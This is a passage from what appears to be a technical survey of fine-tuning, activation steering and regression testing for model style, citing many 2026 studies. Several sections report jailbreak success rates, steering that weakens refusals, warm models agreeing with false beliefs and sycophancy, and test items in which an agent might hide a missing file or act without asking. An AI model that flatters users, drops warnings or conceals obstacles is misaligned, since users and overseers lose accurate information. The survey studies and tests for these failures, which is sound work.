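
| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy with the worst persona | Persona consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 28.6% | 3.19 |
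| Imitating ordinary solutions | 34.6% | 30.3% | 2.53 |
| Imitating solutions rewritten in character | 37.4% | 24.8% | 3.31 |
| Reinforcement learning for correctness | 46.8% | 34.0% | 3.06 |
| The same, with a random persona in each prompt | 47.1% | 41.0% | 3.41 |

Correctness training lowered persona consistency only from 3.19 to 3.06, a drop that could be due to chance. Training the model to imitate ordinary solutions lowered it much more. Oh and colleagues report that a judge found Llama-3.1-8B more convincing as a kindergartener than the much larger Qwen3-32B, which had been through correctness training, but the two models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

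The last row is more useful. Oh and colleagues put a randomly chosen persona in each training prompt but still rewarded only correct answers. This version had the best average accuracy, and it did far better under its worst persona and stayed in character more consistently than the original. The test personas were different from the training ones. This suggests that developers can get around the catch in the theorem by putting the style in the prompt and keeping it out of the reward. However, this reward can't teach a style that the model can't already produce when asked, and the results come from one model trained on one kind of problem.

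In the two imitation rows, training on in-character solutions cut accuracy by about five points, while training on ordinary solutions cut it by about eight. Most or all of the loss therefore probably came from imitating someone else's solutions rather than from the style.

### Learning from the model's own outputs or from a teacher's

Several papers in 2026 generalized from results like these, arguing that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning because the model copies text that it would not have written itself. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) dispute this in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*.

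Researchers compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, which uses the same demonstrations but trains on the model's own text. A copy of the model gets the question and a teacher's demonstration, while the model being trained gets only the question and writes an answer. At each word of that answer, training moves the model's predictions towards the copy's.

Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, on using software tools and on questions from the American bar exam. They also measured the average loss over nine older skills, including coding, mathematics, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. For each method, they chose the training settings that gave the best sum of new gains and retained skills:

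| New task | Training text | Gain on the new task | Loss of old skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Teacher's | 34.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Chemistry | Model's own | 37.0 points | 3.2 points |
| Tool use | Teacher's | 28.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Tool use | Model's own | 28.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Bar exam | Teacher's | 23.3 points | 9.9 points |
| Bar exam | Model's own | 26.7 points | 5.4 points |

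On two of the three tasks, ordinary fine-tuning to copy a teacher did about as well as self-distillation. The exception was the bar exam, where self-distillation gained 18.5 points and ordinary fine-tuning gained 7.3 when the loss of existing skills was limited to three points. Training on the model's own text also gave good results over a wider range of settings, so it is the safer choice for someone who can do only one or two training runs. However, it is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding forgetting.

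Liang and colleagues proved that copying a teacher can cause some errors. This is compatible with Joshi and colleagues' finding that the loss is often small with careful settings.

### Learning rate and batch size

The learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the batch size (the number of examples per update) mattered most. In one comparison on tool use, lowering both reduced the gain on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 more points on old skills. On chemistry, the settings that scored highest on the new task gained 2.2 points more on it than the balanced settings did, but lost 7.1 points more on old skills.

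Developers who choose settings only by performance on the new task will often make this bad trade without noticing. Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign within the training run, such as how far the weights had moved, but found none. They could detect the loss only by testing the model's old skills.

Most of the loss appeared on tasks where the model had to write something, such as code, mathematics and responses to harmful requests. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests stayed fairly stable. A developer who relied on multiple-choice tests would have missed most of the damage, much as standard tests did not reveal most of the errors in warm models.

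At safe learning rates, models trained with small batches generally learned the new task as well as those trained with large batches, probably because small batches allow more updates in the same number of passes through the data. Small batches also didn't cause extra forgetting. A third pass at a low learning rate didn't fully make up for the smaller gains.

Joshi and colleagues suggest a search that took four training runs per task instead of 21. It starts with the smallest batch and a mid-range learning rate. If scores on the old skills fall by more than two points, the developer tries a lower rate, and otherwise a higher one. The search found the best settings for two tasks and fell 2.7 points short on the bar exam. They also found that three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusals, led to the same choice of settings as all nine. Using three tests is convenient for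 tracking the average, but it would miss the loss of a skill they don't cover, such as warning about alcohol.

These experiments taught new skills rather than new styles. A developer could apply the method to style by scoring manner instead of performance on the new task, but nobody has shown that the trade-off would be as favourable. Still, the effect is large enough to cast doubt on comparisons between studies with different learning rates, including the studies of warmth.

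### Words that contradict a confident prediction

A developer can also keep the teacher's examples but train less on the parts most likely to do damage. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, identify these as "confident conflicts", places where the model gives one next word a probability close to 1 but the example has a different word. In their illustration, the model strongly predicts "ball" for a picture, but the label is "truncated icosahedron". Fitting that label requires a large change to the weights, which can disturb other things the model has learned.

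A model may give the correct word a low probability because it is unsure, so low probability alone doesn't identify a conflict. Diao and colleagues therefore also measure entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one word and high when it spreads that probability over many. In a first experiment, they ignored words in the lowest 15% on both measures. This nearly eliminated the forgetting, but the model also learned less of the new task.

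Their main method keeps every word and gives each one a weight:

weight = entropy over the 20 likeliest words ÷ ln 20

If the model gives one word 99% and another 1%, the weight is about 0.02, so the example has almost no effect there. If all 20 words are equally likely, the weight is 1. They trained three models on mathematics and compared the changes in score with those from ordinary fine-tuning:

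| Model | Mathematics: ordinary / weighted | General skills: ordinary / weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +1.1 / +1.0 | −4.6 / −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +22.7 / +21.7 | −3.2 / −1.1 |
| GLM4-9B | +5.6 / +4.9 | −6.0 / −3.9 |

The weighting prevented between a third and three quarters of the loss and lowered mathematics scores by at most one point. Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that a lower learning rate might have a similar effect, so a developer should compare the two before adopting the more complicated method.

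The problem is more serious for style, because a new style often consists of confident conflicts. If an assistant almost always opens with "Great question!" and the developer wants it to start with the dose, the first word of every new example contradicts a confident prediction. Training that ignores those words may preserve the old habit. Diao and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, medicine and agent tasks, where the new content matters more than the opening words. The method could still be useful after the assistant has learned the style, or if the developer exempts the words that carry the style.

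### The training objective

A training objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six objectives on the same tasks. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Two others, DPO and ORPO, train on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and ORPO also trains the model to imitate the preferred answer. The fourth adds a KL penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. The fifth marks examples with a control word such as "safe". The sixth, inoculation prompting, explicitly asks for bad behaviour in some training prompts, so that the model links the behaviour to the request and doesn't show it otherwise.

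With little training, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) succeeded about equally often whatever the training objective. With more training, the results differed by objective. After 800,000 tokens of school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B reached 73.5% accuracy with inoculation prompting, and jailbreaks succeeded 9.3% of the time. With ORPO, jailbreaks succeeded only slightly less often, at 8.7%, but accuracy was much lower, at 60.0%.

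Vennemeyer and colleagues' averages over all five jailbreaks and all amounts of training don't support their description of ordinary fine-tuning as one of the most vulnerable objectives and the KL penalty as protective. On school mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded 6.8% of the time with ORPO, 8.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 11.5% with the KL penalty. On the other three datasets, every objective fell between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error large enough to explain the differences. ORPO's advantage is also hard to attribute to the objective alone, because its training used rejected answers, including unsafe ones, and ordinary fine-tuning did not. DPO used them too and did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, so these examples can't be the whole explanation.

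The KL penalty did better on another measure, which was how often models agreed with statements expressing narcissistic, manipulative or callous attitudes. With enough training, agreement rose in models trained by ordinary fine-tuning, DPO or inoculation prompting, but it did not change significantly in models trained with ORPO or the KL penalty. This is encouraging for developers who want to change one trait without changing the rest of the model's character.

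Diao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, which reduced the loss of general skills in Qwen3-4B from 4.6 points to 1.5. It didn't help in the other two models, and in Qwen2.5-32B it cut the gain in mathematics from 22.7 points to 9.8. The penalty restricts changes whether or not the developer wants them. This evidence suggests that training objectives are worth testing, but it doesn't show that any of them is a safe default.

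The choice of training examples may matter more than any of these, as it did for the robot arms trained on mixed tasks and the models trained on warm answers that resembled the tests.

### How far a trait spreads, and which layers to train

A trait can also appear where nobody wanted it. For example, a hospital may want its assistant to be warm with patients but neutral in reports to doctors. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied how far a trait spreads beyond the subject of its training examples. They used two bad traits, giving unsafe advice and flattering the user, and five models from four families. They trained the models on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the trait appeared in other subjects, such as home repairs.

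When training changed all the layers, the results for each pair of subjects fell close to a line:

probit(rate in the other subject) = a + b × probit(rate in the training subject)

The probit turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The slope b measures how strongly the trait in one subject follows the trait in the other.

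Suppose a = −1 and b = 0.6. If the model gives unsafe advice on 84% of medical questions, the formula gives −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, which means unsafe advice on about 34% of home repair questions. Gentler training might reduce the home repair figure to 16%, but the medical figure would fall to 50%. This moves the model along the line, and the trait spreads less only because the model has learned less of it.

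Changing most training settings moved models along roughly the same line. These settings included the learning rate, the amount of training, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and whether training used low-rank adapters or adjusted every weight. In Qwen2.5-14B, neither adapters nor weight decay changed the slope by more than 0.13.

Training only some layers did change the slope for unsafe advice. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three consecutive layers at a time. From medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. The last layers gave a lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons. In Qwen2.5-14B, training only the last three layers typically lowered the slope by 0.28 compared with training all layers.

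A lower slope reduces spread only when the model has learned the trait well. In the example with a = −1, reducing the slope b from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the spread from 34% to 24% when the trait appears in 84% of medical answers. When the trait appears in only 16%, the same change raises the spread from about 5% to 10%. The constant a can also change, so a developer should compare actual rates as well as slopes.

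Whichever layers were trained, models flattered users about as often in new subjects as in the one used for training. Flattery is much closer to a manner of speaking than unsafe advice is, so this suggests that warmth or tone may also be hard to limit to one setting. For developers who want the same manner everywhere, examples from one subject may be enough. Nobody has yet made this comparison for brevity, warmth or caution.

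The line can also reduce testing, because a developer who has measured several versions of a model in both subjects can estimate the spread in the next version by testing only the training subject. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation were good for flattery, with a typical R² of 0.94 (1 would be perfect), but weaker for unsafe advice, at 0.67. For one pair of subjects, OLMo-3-7B followed a much flatter line than the other models. The line predicts only how often the trait appears, so a developer can't use it to detect whether a model has forgotten how to do something.

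### Keeping the original model in use

A developer can also limit the damage from changing a model by keeping the original and using both. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), the fine-tuned model answers first, then the original model receives that answer and writes the final reply.

One model fine-tuned to estimate the nutrients in a meal had learned its output format so thoroughly that it gave a carbohydrate value for "Hello, world!" On average, the original models recognised 98.8% of such messages as unrelated to food, but the fine-tuned models recognised only 22.6%. Using the original and fine-tuned models together raised this to 98.0% and kept most of the improvement in the estimates. Across eight pairs of mathematics models, fine-tuning raised accuracy on a hard competition from 11.3% to 56.0%, and using both models gave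 53.8%. Fine-tuning also cut success at following instructions from 71.3% to 52.7%, but using both models brought it back to 69.8%.

This order may not work for style, because the original model writes the text the user reads and could return to its old style. A developer could try the reverse, with the original model answering and the fine-tuned one rewriting. The rewrite might then drop a warning or soften a correction, so it would need the same tests as any other change of style. Either arrangement also requires two models to respond to every question, which is a serious drawback if the aim was to make the assistant faster.

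## Adjusting style inside the network

Instead of training a model, a developer can steer it by changing its activations while it writes. This avoids the lasting forgetting that fine-tuning can cause, because switching the steering off restores the original model. But steering can still make answers wrong while it is on, since changing the activations to adjust style may also change other things.

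### Finding and applying a style direction

Finding a style direction requires two sets of activations that differ only in style. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) describes giving a model the same 10,000 harmless instructions twice, once alone and once with a system prompt asking for a style such as pessimism. At each layer, Xu and Sheng subtracted the average activation without the style from the average with it, much as Fein and colleagues did to find a direction for length. The shared subject matter largely cancels out, but any other difference between the sets remains. If the warm examples agree with the user more often than the neutral ones, the "warmth" direction will also contain some agreement.

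The simplest way to use the direction is to add it to the activations as the model writes:

new activation = old activation + strength × style direction

A strength of 2 may have a small effect in one layer and a large one in another, so Ma and colleagues scale the strength by how much the activations normally vary.

Xu and Sheng write the direction into the weights instead. If r is the style direction scaled to length 1, and W is a matrix that writes to the activations, the edit is

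new W = W + α r rᵀ W

The added term picks out the part of W's output that lies along r, so the edit multiplies that part by 1 + α and leaves the rest unchanged. With α = 1.2, the part along r becomes 2.2 times as large, while subtracting the term with α = 1 removes it. The edited model runs as fast as the original. Unlike addition, which applies the same shift to every word, the edit amplifies whatever part of the output already lies along r.

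### When style and truth overlap

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls two directions entangled if they are not at right angles, because moving the model along one then also moves it along the other. It cites earlier work in which steering a model towards positive sentiment made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

Suppose the activations have only two dimensions. The horizontal axis, (1, 0), represents truthfulness, with false answers further to the right. The style direction is (0.8, 0.6). Steering with strength 2 adds (1.6, 1.2) to the activations, which moves them 1.6 units towards falsehood.

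The developer can remove the horizontal part of the style direction, leaving (0, 0.6). This no longer affects truthfulness, but its effect along the original style direction is 0 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or 36% of what it was. Getting the same amount of style takes about 2.8 times the strength, which makes the total push (0, 3.33), two thirds longer than the original.

In general, if c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions (0 at right angles, 1 when they coincide), a share of 1 − c² of the effect remains. Removing a slight overlap therefore barely weakens the effect. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), which makes directions perpendicular before steering, gives an example of two related concepts, coordination and power, with a correlation of 0.87. If c were that high, only 24% of the effect would remain, and the developer would need about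 four times the strength to make up for the loss.

### Why strong pushes and right angles both cause trouble

A longer push is a problem in itself because it shrinks everything else when the model rescales its activations to a standard size, which most language models do before each layer processes them. Suppose an activation has a truth component of length 3 and other content of length 4 at right angles to it, for a total length of 5. Adding a style push of length 12, at right angles to both, leaves the truth component unchanged but raises the total length to 13. Truth's share of the length falls from 3/5 to 3/13, so after rescaling, the next layer receives less than half as much of the truth signal as before.

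Very strong pushes can also produce activations unlike any that occurred in training, and the text may stop making sense. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) therefore first finds how far each of its 67 behaviours can be steered before the text degrades, then measures how steering one behaviour changes the others.

Later layers can also combine directions that were separate earlier. Suppose a later neuron starts a correction when the signal that the user is wrong exceeds the style signal:

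output = the larger of 0 and (error signal − style signal)

With an error signal of 2 and no style signal, the output is 2. If steering raises the style signal to 3, the output drops to 0 and the correction never starts, although the error signal is still 2. *Parasite Features* (2026) similarly distinguishes features that are unrelated in the training data from directions that don't interact in the model's computation. It adds that a model may have ways of offsetting such interactions in normal operation. Those may not work when a developer steers the model outside that range.

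In a real case from research on sycophancy, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with persona directions that had not been extracted with sycophancy in mind. According to the summary in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the directions for doubtful and scrutinising personas achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction in sycophancy that a purpose-built direction did, although they were largely independent of it geometrically. A developer who had checked only the angles between the directions would not have expected this welcome side effect.

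A model also can't keep all its concepts at right angles to each other. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that three independent concepts can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions, so changing one must affect another. Real networks have thousands of dimensions but probably represent even more concepts.

### Separating style from truth

In *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that steering a model towards a style can badly damage its truthfulness. They looked for the cause in the attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier words. The style and truth directions were close to perpendicular in different heads, but overlapped more in heads sensitive to both style and truth.

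Their method, StyliTruth, leaves the style directions in those shared heads unchanged, removes the style part from the truth directions, and then pushes along both. In the two-dimensional example, the cleaned truth direction is (−0.6, 0.8), which is perpendicular to the style direction. A push of 2.67 along it adds (−1.6, 2.13) and cancels the drift towards falsehood without weakening the style. The two pushes add up to (0, 3.33), the same result as the stronger, cleaned style push. StyliTruth also varies the strength from word to word, pushing harder when the activations are further from the target.

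The researchers steered Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat towards Shakespeare's English and towards the Chinese of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic novel. They then asked it questions from TruthfulQA. The table gives the share of answers in the right style, then the share that were both true and informative:

| Method | Shakespeare: style / truth | Chinese novel: style / truth |
|---|---|---|
| StyliTruth | 97.5% / 38.9% | 91.3% / 50.0% |
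| DRESS (an earlier adaptive method) | 97.5% / 33.3% | 98.8% / 30.6% |
| CAA (adds the average difference) | 81.3% / 13.9% | 96.3% / 29.2% |
| LM Steer | 38.8% / 23.6% | 7.5% / 59.7% |

Shen and colleagues don't report a score for the model without steering, so the size of the collapse is uncertain. The closest substitute is LM Steer in Chinese, which hardly changed the style and scored 59.7%. StyliTruth scored about 10 points lower than that, and DRESS about 29 points lower.

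The test was also small. Every truth score in the table is a multiple of 1/72, which suggests 72 questions. If so, StyliTruth leads DRESS by four answers in English and 14 in Chinese. Only the Chinese result is convincing. StyliTruth also had some advantage because it learned its truth directions from TruthfulQA examples.

Comparing versions of the method is more informative. In Chinese, truth fell from 50.0% to 31.9% when the researchers did not separate the two sets of directions, and to 20.2% when they left out the word-by-word strengths. Adjusting the strength for each word therefore mattered at least as much as separating the directions.

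### Two methods that report little loss

Xu and Sheng report that their weight edit preserves a model's core capabilities. On six tests of knowledge, reasoning and common sense, Llama-3-8B lost between 0.5 and 1.0 points, which supports the claim. But its TruthfulQA score fell from 59.1% to 55.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell by about the same amount. Xu and Sheng suggest that the edit makes the model slightly more likely to state things confidently without support, which would be undesirable in the hospital's assistant.

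They also had GPT-4 rate the answers to 320 harmless prompts, averaged over eight styles including happy, sad, concise and poetic:

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Quality out of 10 | Answers in the right style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.89 | 0% |
| System prompt | 7.62 | 99% |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 7.71 | 82% |
| Weight edit | 7.13 | 95% |
| Weight edit, then DPO | 7.95 | 96% |

For single styles, Xu and Sheng's figures show system prompts beating the edit on both quality and style, although they describe the edit as matching prompts on quality and beating them on style. The edit did better only with mixed styles, where 92% to 95% of its answers fitted the requested styles, compared with 75% for a prompt. The quality score is also hard to interpret because GPT-4 was instructed to count adherence to the style as part of quality. Xu and Sheng give no separate results for programming,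 worked mathematics or correcting a mistaken user.

The edit had little effect on safety, with unsafe answers to harmful requests rising from 5% to 7%. When the model refused such a request, it usually gave a short, ordinary refusal without the style, perhaps because the push towards refusal was much larger than the push towards the style.

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about personality traits. They found directions for ten traits, such as outgoing, careless and compassionate, and built a system that sets the strength of each trait before every reply. With the system running, scores on the MMLU knowledge test changed by at most one point in three models, and TruthfulQA scores stayed level or rose by two or three points.

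This is weak evidence that steering is harmless. On MMLU, the system chose strengths near zero, and it ignores any strength of 0.5 or less, so the test mostly measured an unsteered model. On TruthfulQA, the system made the model more dependable, which barely tests how an outgoing or careless personality affects accuracy. The results do support leaving steering off when a question doesn't call for it.

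Feng and colleagues tested safety by steering one trait at a time, at a fixed strength. Attacks on the unsteered Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 25.3% of the time. Steering the model to be inventive raised this to 29.8%, steering it to be careless raised it to 29.1%, and steering it to prefer routine lowered it to 20.5%. Refusal therefore shifted by up to five points in either direction, though without margins of error the smaller shifts could be noise. Steering toward compassion, the trait closest to warmth, made almost no difference (24.1%), but the model already scored 91 out of 100 for compassion and gained only five points from steering.

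They also tested whether traits interfere with one another. With the outgoing push held constant, one extra unit of compassion raised agreeableness by about 5.3 points and extraversion by only 0.6. These two traits separated well, but they were the only pair tested. Nervousness and carelessness, whose directions overlap, would have been a harder test.

### Steering during training

Preventative steering is a way of keeping an unwanted trait out of a model during fine-tuning. The developer adds the trait's direction to the activations during training, so that training shifts the weights less toward the trait, and stops adding it afterwards. Its proponents recommended it because it preserves MMLU scores. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) checked whether it also preserves refusals.

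Researchers fine-tuned three models on examples of hallucination (stating invented facts) and, separately, on examples of sycophancy. With hallucination steering at full strength, the success rate of harmful requests on the HarmBench test fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 91.2% to 6.3% in Qwen2.5-14B. The steering changed refusal more than hallucination, which fell much less and still scored at least 70% in all three models.

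The large apparent safety gain is measured from poor starting points. Training on the hallucination data seems to have badly damaged the models' ability to refuse unsafe requests, and steering may only have prevented some of that damage. Tang and colleagues also report only how the models handled unsafe requests, so part of the improvement could come from the models refusing requests more often in general, including harmless ones.

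Sycophancy steering gave mixed results. In Llama, success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while unsafe compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. The largest unfavourable change was in Qwen2.5-14B, where unsafe compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59% even though the HarmBench result did not change. Each figure comes from a single run without a confidence interval, so the small shifts in Llama could be due to chance. MMLU scores moved by no more than 2.1 points as the steering strength varied, and did not reflect these changes.

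*SteeringSafety* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about steering during use. Suppressing refusal affected nearly every other measured behaviour except performance on advanced science questions, whereas reducing hallucination generally had few side effects. The side effects depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, so finding few in one model doesn't show that another model will have few.

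### Speed and caution directions in robots

Vision-language-action models contain language models, so they may also have directions for words like "slow" and "careful". In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues looked for neurons whose output favours such words and held groups of them at a fixed level. In simulation, doing this to "fast" neurons produced movements 28% larger on average than doing it to "slow" ones.

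On a real arm, the "slow" group produced the slowest movements and the "low" group the lowest path, and both had more effect than adding the word to the instruction. The "fast" and "high" groups had almost no effect. In the speed test, however, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements while the computer recorded what the steered model would have done, so it is unknown whether a slowed arm would still have put the toy on the plate. Häon and colleagues warn that a group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", a confusion that a hospital asking for a careful robot needs to avoid.

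Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, did measure success. They tried to speed up OpenVLA, an open robot model, on four groups of simulated tasks. Besides fixed strengths, they tested a feedback controller, which adjusts the strength as the arm moves, and a learned controller trained on both speed and success. These are averages over the four groups:

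| Steering | Speed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 cm/s | 71.4% |
| Fixed, strength 5 | 14.4 cm/s | 71.6% |
| Fixed, strength 10 | 14.1 cm/s | 57.9% |
| Fixed, strength 20 | 12.3 cm/s | 1.9% |
| Feedback controller | 14.3 cm/s | 72.5% |
| Learned controller | 14.2 cm/s | 76.1% |

The strongest fixed push ruined the robot's work and made it slower on average. The controllers kept success high but hardly changed the speed, so these results don't show that speed can be adjusted separately from success. Results were more encouraging on a second set of tasks, where the learned controller raised the speed from 16.9 to 21.4 while success rose from 40% to 48.9%. A fixed push raised the speed to 25.2 but cut success to 14.9%. The learned controller needs separate training for each task, which removes much of the convenience of steering.

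Babu and colleagues think speed is difficult because it depends on how the arm's position changes over time, whereas the model chooses each action from the current observation alone. Height and grip may be easier. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues trained a simple formula to predict such a feature from π0.5's activations. When the prediction falls outside the user's desired range, their method makes the smallest change to the activations that brings it back, and otherwise it leaves them unchanged.

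They used this to make a real arm pick up a mug of coffee by the handle instead of the rim, where one of its fingers would go into the coffee. The arm chose the handle in 14% of attempts without help, 46% with a written instruction and 74% with steering, and it picked up the mug every time. Steering added about 1% to the computing time. It also limited how high the arm lifted an object while task success stayed high, but restricting the commanded movements did this too, without needing access to the network's activations.

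None of these experiments covers distance from people. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) describes steering as underexplored in models that guide robots through buildings, so the hospital can't yet rely on it to keep its delivery robot away from visitors.

### When to steer

A system prompt is usually the better first choice for a language model. It needs no access to the network's internals, and in Xu and Sheng's comparison it gave better answers than the weight edit. Steering is attractive when a prompt can't set a style to the right degree, when the developer wants to blend styles, or when lengthy standing instructions take up too much of the context window. Steering is also easy to vary, so one model could be brisk with doctors and gentle with patients.

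Training is the better choice when the model can't already produce the desired style. Xu and Sheng's edits could bring out a poetic voice but not the expertise of a botanist specialising in subtropical orchids. Training can also teach a model when to use a style. A short round of training after the weight edit recovered the lost quality. If a style appears in the wrong subjects, training only some layers is another option to test.

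The case for steering is stronger for robot arms, because written preferences often have little effect on their models and new demonstrations are expensive. The best features to steer are those that software can measure during the movement, such as height or grip, because the push can then stop once the feature reaches its target. If the push is fixed, the developer should start it weak and raise it only while task success stays above the floor.

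## Testing for regressions in safety-relevant skills

Every method described so far, from a line in a system prompt to a push on the activations, can weaken a skill that nobody meant to change. General tests often miss the loss. The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard benchmarks while agreeing with more false beliefs, and Claude Code's word limits passed several weeks of internal testing. A developer who wants to find such losses before users do has to look for them deliberately:

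1. List the skills that the new manner could weaken.
2. Write tests in which the manner and the skill pull apart.
3. Run the old and new versions on the same items.
4. Decide in advance how much loss is tolerable.
5. Count the items that flip, as well as comparing averages.
6. Release the new version in stages, with a rule for reversing the release.

### Writing items that set manner against skill

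The most useful items are those where dropping the skill is the easiest way to show the new manner. "What is the capital of Australia?" won't reveal whether a warm model has stopped correcting people, because there is nothing unkind about answering "Canberra". These items would be more revealing:

| Change of manner | Skill at risk | Test item |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer | Correcting a false belief | A grieving user believes that antibiotics cure flu and asks how many to take |
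| Shorter | Giving a warning | A user wants the dose of a painkiller in under 50 words, and the drug is dangerous with alcohol |
| Fewer progress notes | Reporting an obstacle | An agent has to combine three files, one of which is missing |
| Fewer interruptions | Asking before acting | An agent has to tidy a shared folder that holds a colleague's only copy of a report |
| Faster | Stopping for a person | Someone steps out of a doorway into the path of a robot at its new top speed |
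| More cautious | Helping with a legitimate request | A nurse asks for the largest safe dose of paracetamol |

Each test item needs a matching item without the conflict. If the new version corrects the belief about antibiotics for a calm user but not for a grieving one, it still has the knowledge, and the user's grief stops the correction. If it fails both, the developer should check whether the skill is lost or only hidden. The suite also needs items where the right response is to do nothing special, such as a drug that needs no alcohol warning or a person who stays in the doorway. Without these items, a model that warns about everything or a robot that never moves would get full marks.

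HARP-Bench, the robot benchmark with animated people, shows how much results can depend on what the person does. Zhou and colleagues tested an expert program that had the exact positions of the objects but no information about the person. When the person did part of the job, the program succeeded in 47% of runs at sorting objects, 91% at putting an object in a cabinet and 34% at stacking bowls. When the person interrupted the same three jobs, it never succeeded. A buyer who tested only with helpful people would have thought the program fairly capable. Zhou and colleagues also point out that their animated people follow scripts and don't adapt to the robot as real people would, so a hospital would still need to run trials on site.

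The developer should keep some test items out of the tuning process, because rewriting a prompt until the suite passes may only fit the prompt to the items used for tuning.

### Deciding how much loss to tolerate

When a test is small, finding no statistically significant difference between two versions is almost no evidence that the change did no harm, though developers often treat it as proof. Suppose the hospital's old assistant gives the right warning on 95 of 100 questions and the new one on 92, having lost five warnings and gained two. If losses and gains were equally likely, seven changes would split at least this unevenly 45% of the time, so the difference isn't significant. But the results are also compatible with a true loss of about seven percentage points.

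A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version. The developer fixes a margin in advance, such as two points, and approves the new version only if the results make a loss that large unlikely:

observed loss + 1.645 × standard error < margin

The standard error measures how much the observed loss would vary by chance between tests. The factor 1.645 gives a one-sided error of 5%, so a version whose true loss equals the margin passes only 5% of the time.

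If the old version succeeds 95% of the time, a margin of two points lets failures rise from five in 100 to seven, which is 40% more. In a hospital where 1,000 answers a week call for a warning, 20 more of them would lack one. Before anyone sees the results, the pharmacists should decide whether that is acceptable, because after three months of work on a new version, a loss of 2.5 points starts to look tolerable.

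No test can show that the loss is exactly zero, because the number of items needed grows without limit as the margin shrinks. An owner who can't accept any loss should require the new version to be measurably better, or stop relying on the model for that skill, for example by having ordinary software attach the standard warning to every answer about a drug.

Small losses can also add up. If five releases in a row each lose one point, each may pass when compared with the one before, even though the assistant has lost five points in total. Also comparing each new version with a fixed early version reveals the total loss.

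### How many items a test needs

If the old and new versions answer separate sets of questions, the number of items for each version is roughly

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

where p is the success rate. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning that a version with no true loss passes 80% of the time. With p = 0.95 and a margin of 0.02, the formula gives about 1,470 items for each version.

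If both versions answer the same questions, any item that both get right or both get wrong adds nothing to the difference between them. Only the flips matter, and the number of items becomes

(1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate ÷ margin²

If 4% of items flip, about 620 items are enough. Both versions answer every item, so the developer scores 1,240 answers instead of 2,940.

| Share of items that flip | Items for a 2-point margin | Items for a 1-point margin |
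|---|---|---|
| 2% | 310 | 1,240 |
| 4% | 620 | 2,470 |
| 9.5% | 1,470 | 5,870 |

Testing both versions on the same items usually reduces the number of questions needed, because two versions of a model tend to fail on many of the same items. If their failures were unrelated, as in the last row, 9.5% of items would flip and using the same items would not reduce the number.

Suppose the margin is two points and 25 of 620 items flip. If the new version loses 14 items and gains 11, the observed loss is 0.5 points, the left side of the test is 1.8, and the version passes. If it loses 15 and gains 10, the left side is 2.1 and it fails. To pass, the observed loss has to stay below about 0.7 points. A version whose true loss is half a point, which the hospital would accept, passes only about 58% of the time, so a developer who expects a small loss needs more than 620 items.

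These also have to be 620 different situations. If a developer writes 20 scenarios and has a language model reword each one 31 times, the suite has 620 items, but a model that fails one wording will often fail the others. With a correlation of 0.3 between wordings of the same scenario, the suite provides only about as much information as 62 independent items.

A failure such as a robot hitting someone should almost never happen, but its rate could still be too high even if it never occurs in testing. A robot that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So a robot that passes all 300 trials could still have a failure rate near 1%. In a hospital where people step into the robot's path 50 times a day, that would mean a collision about every two days.

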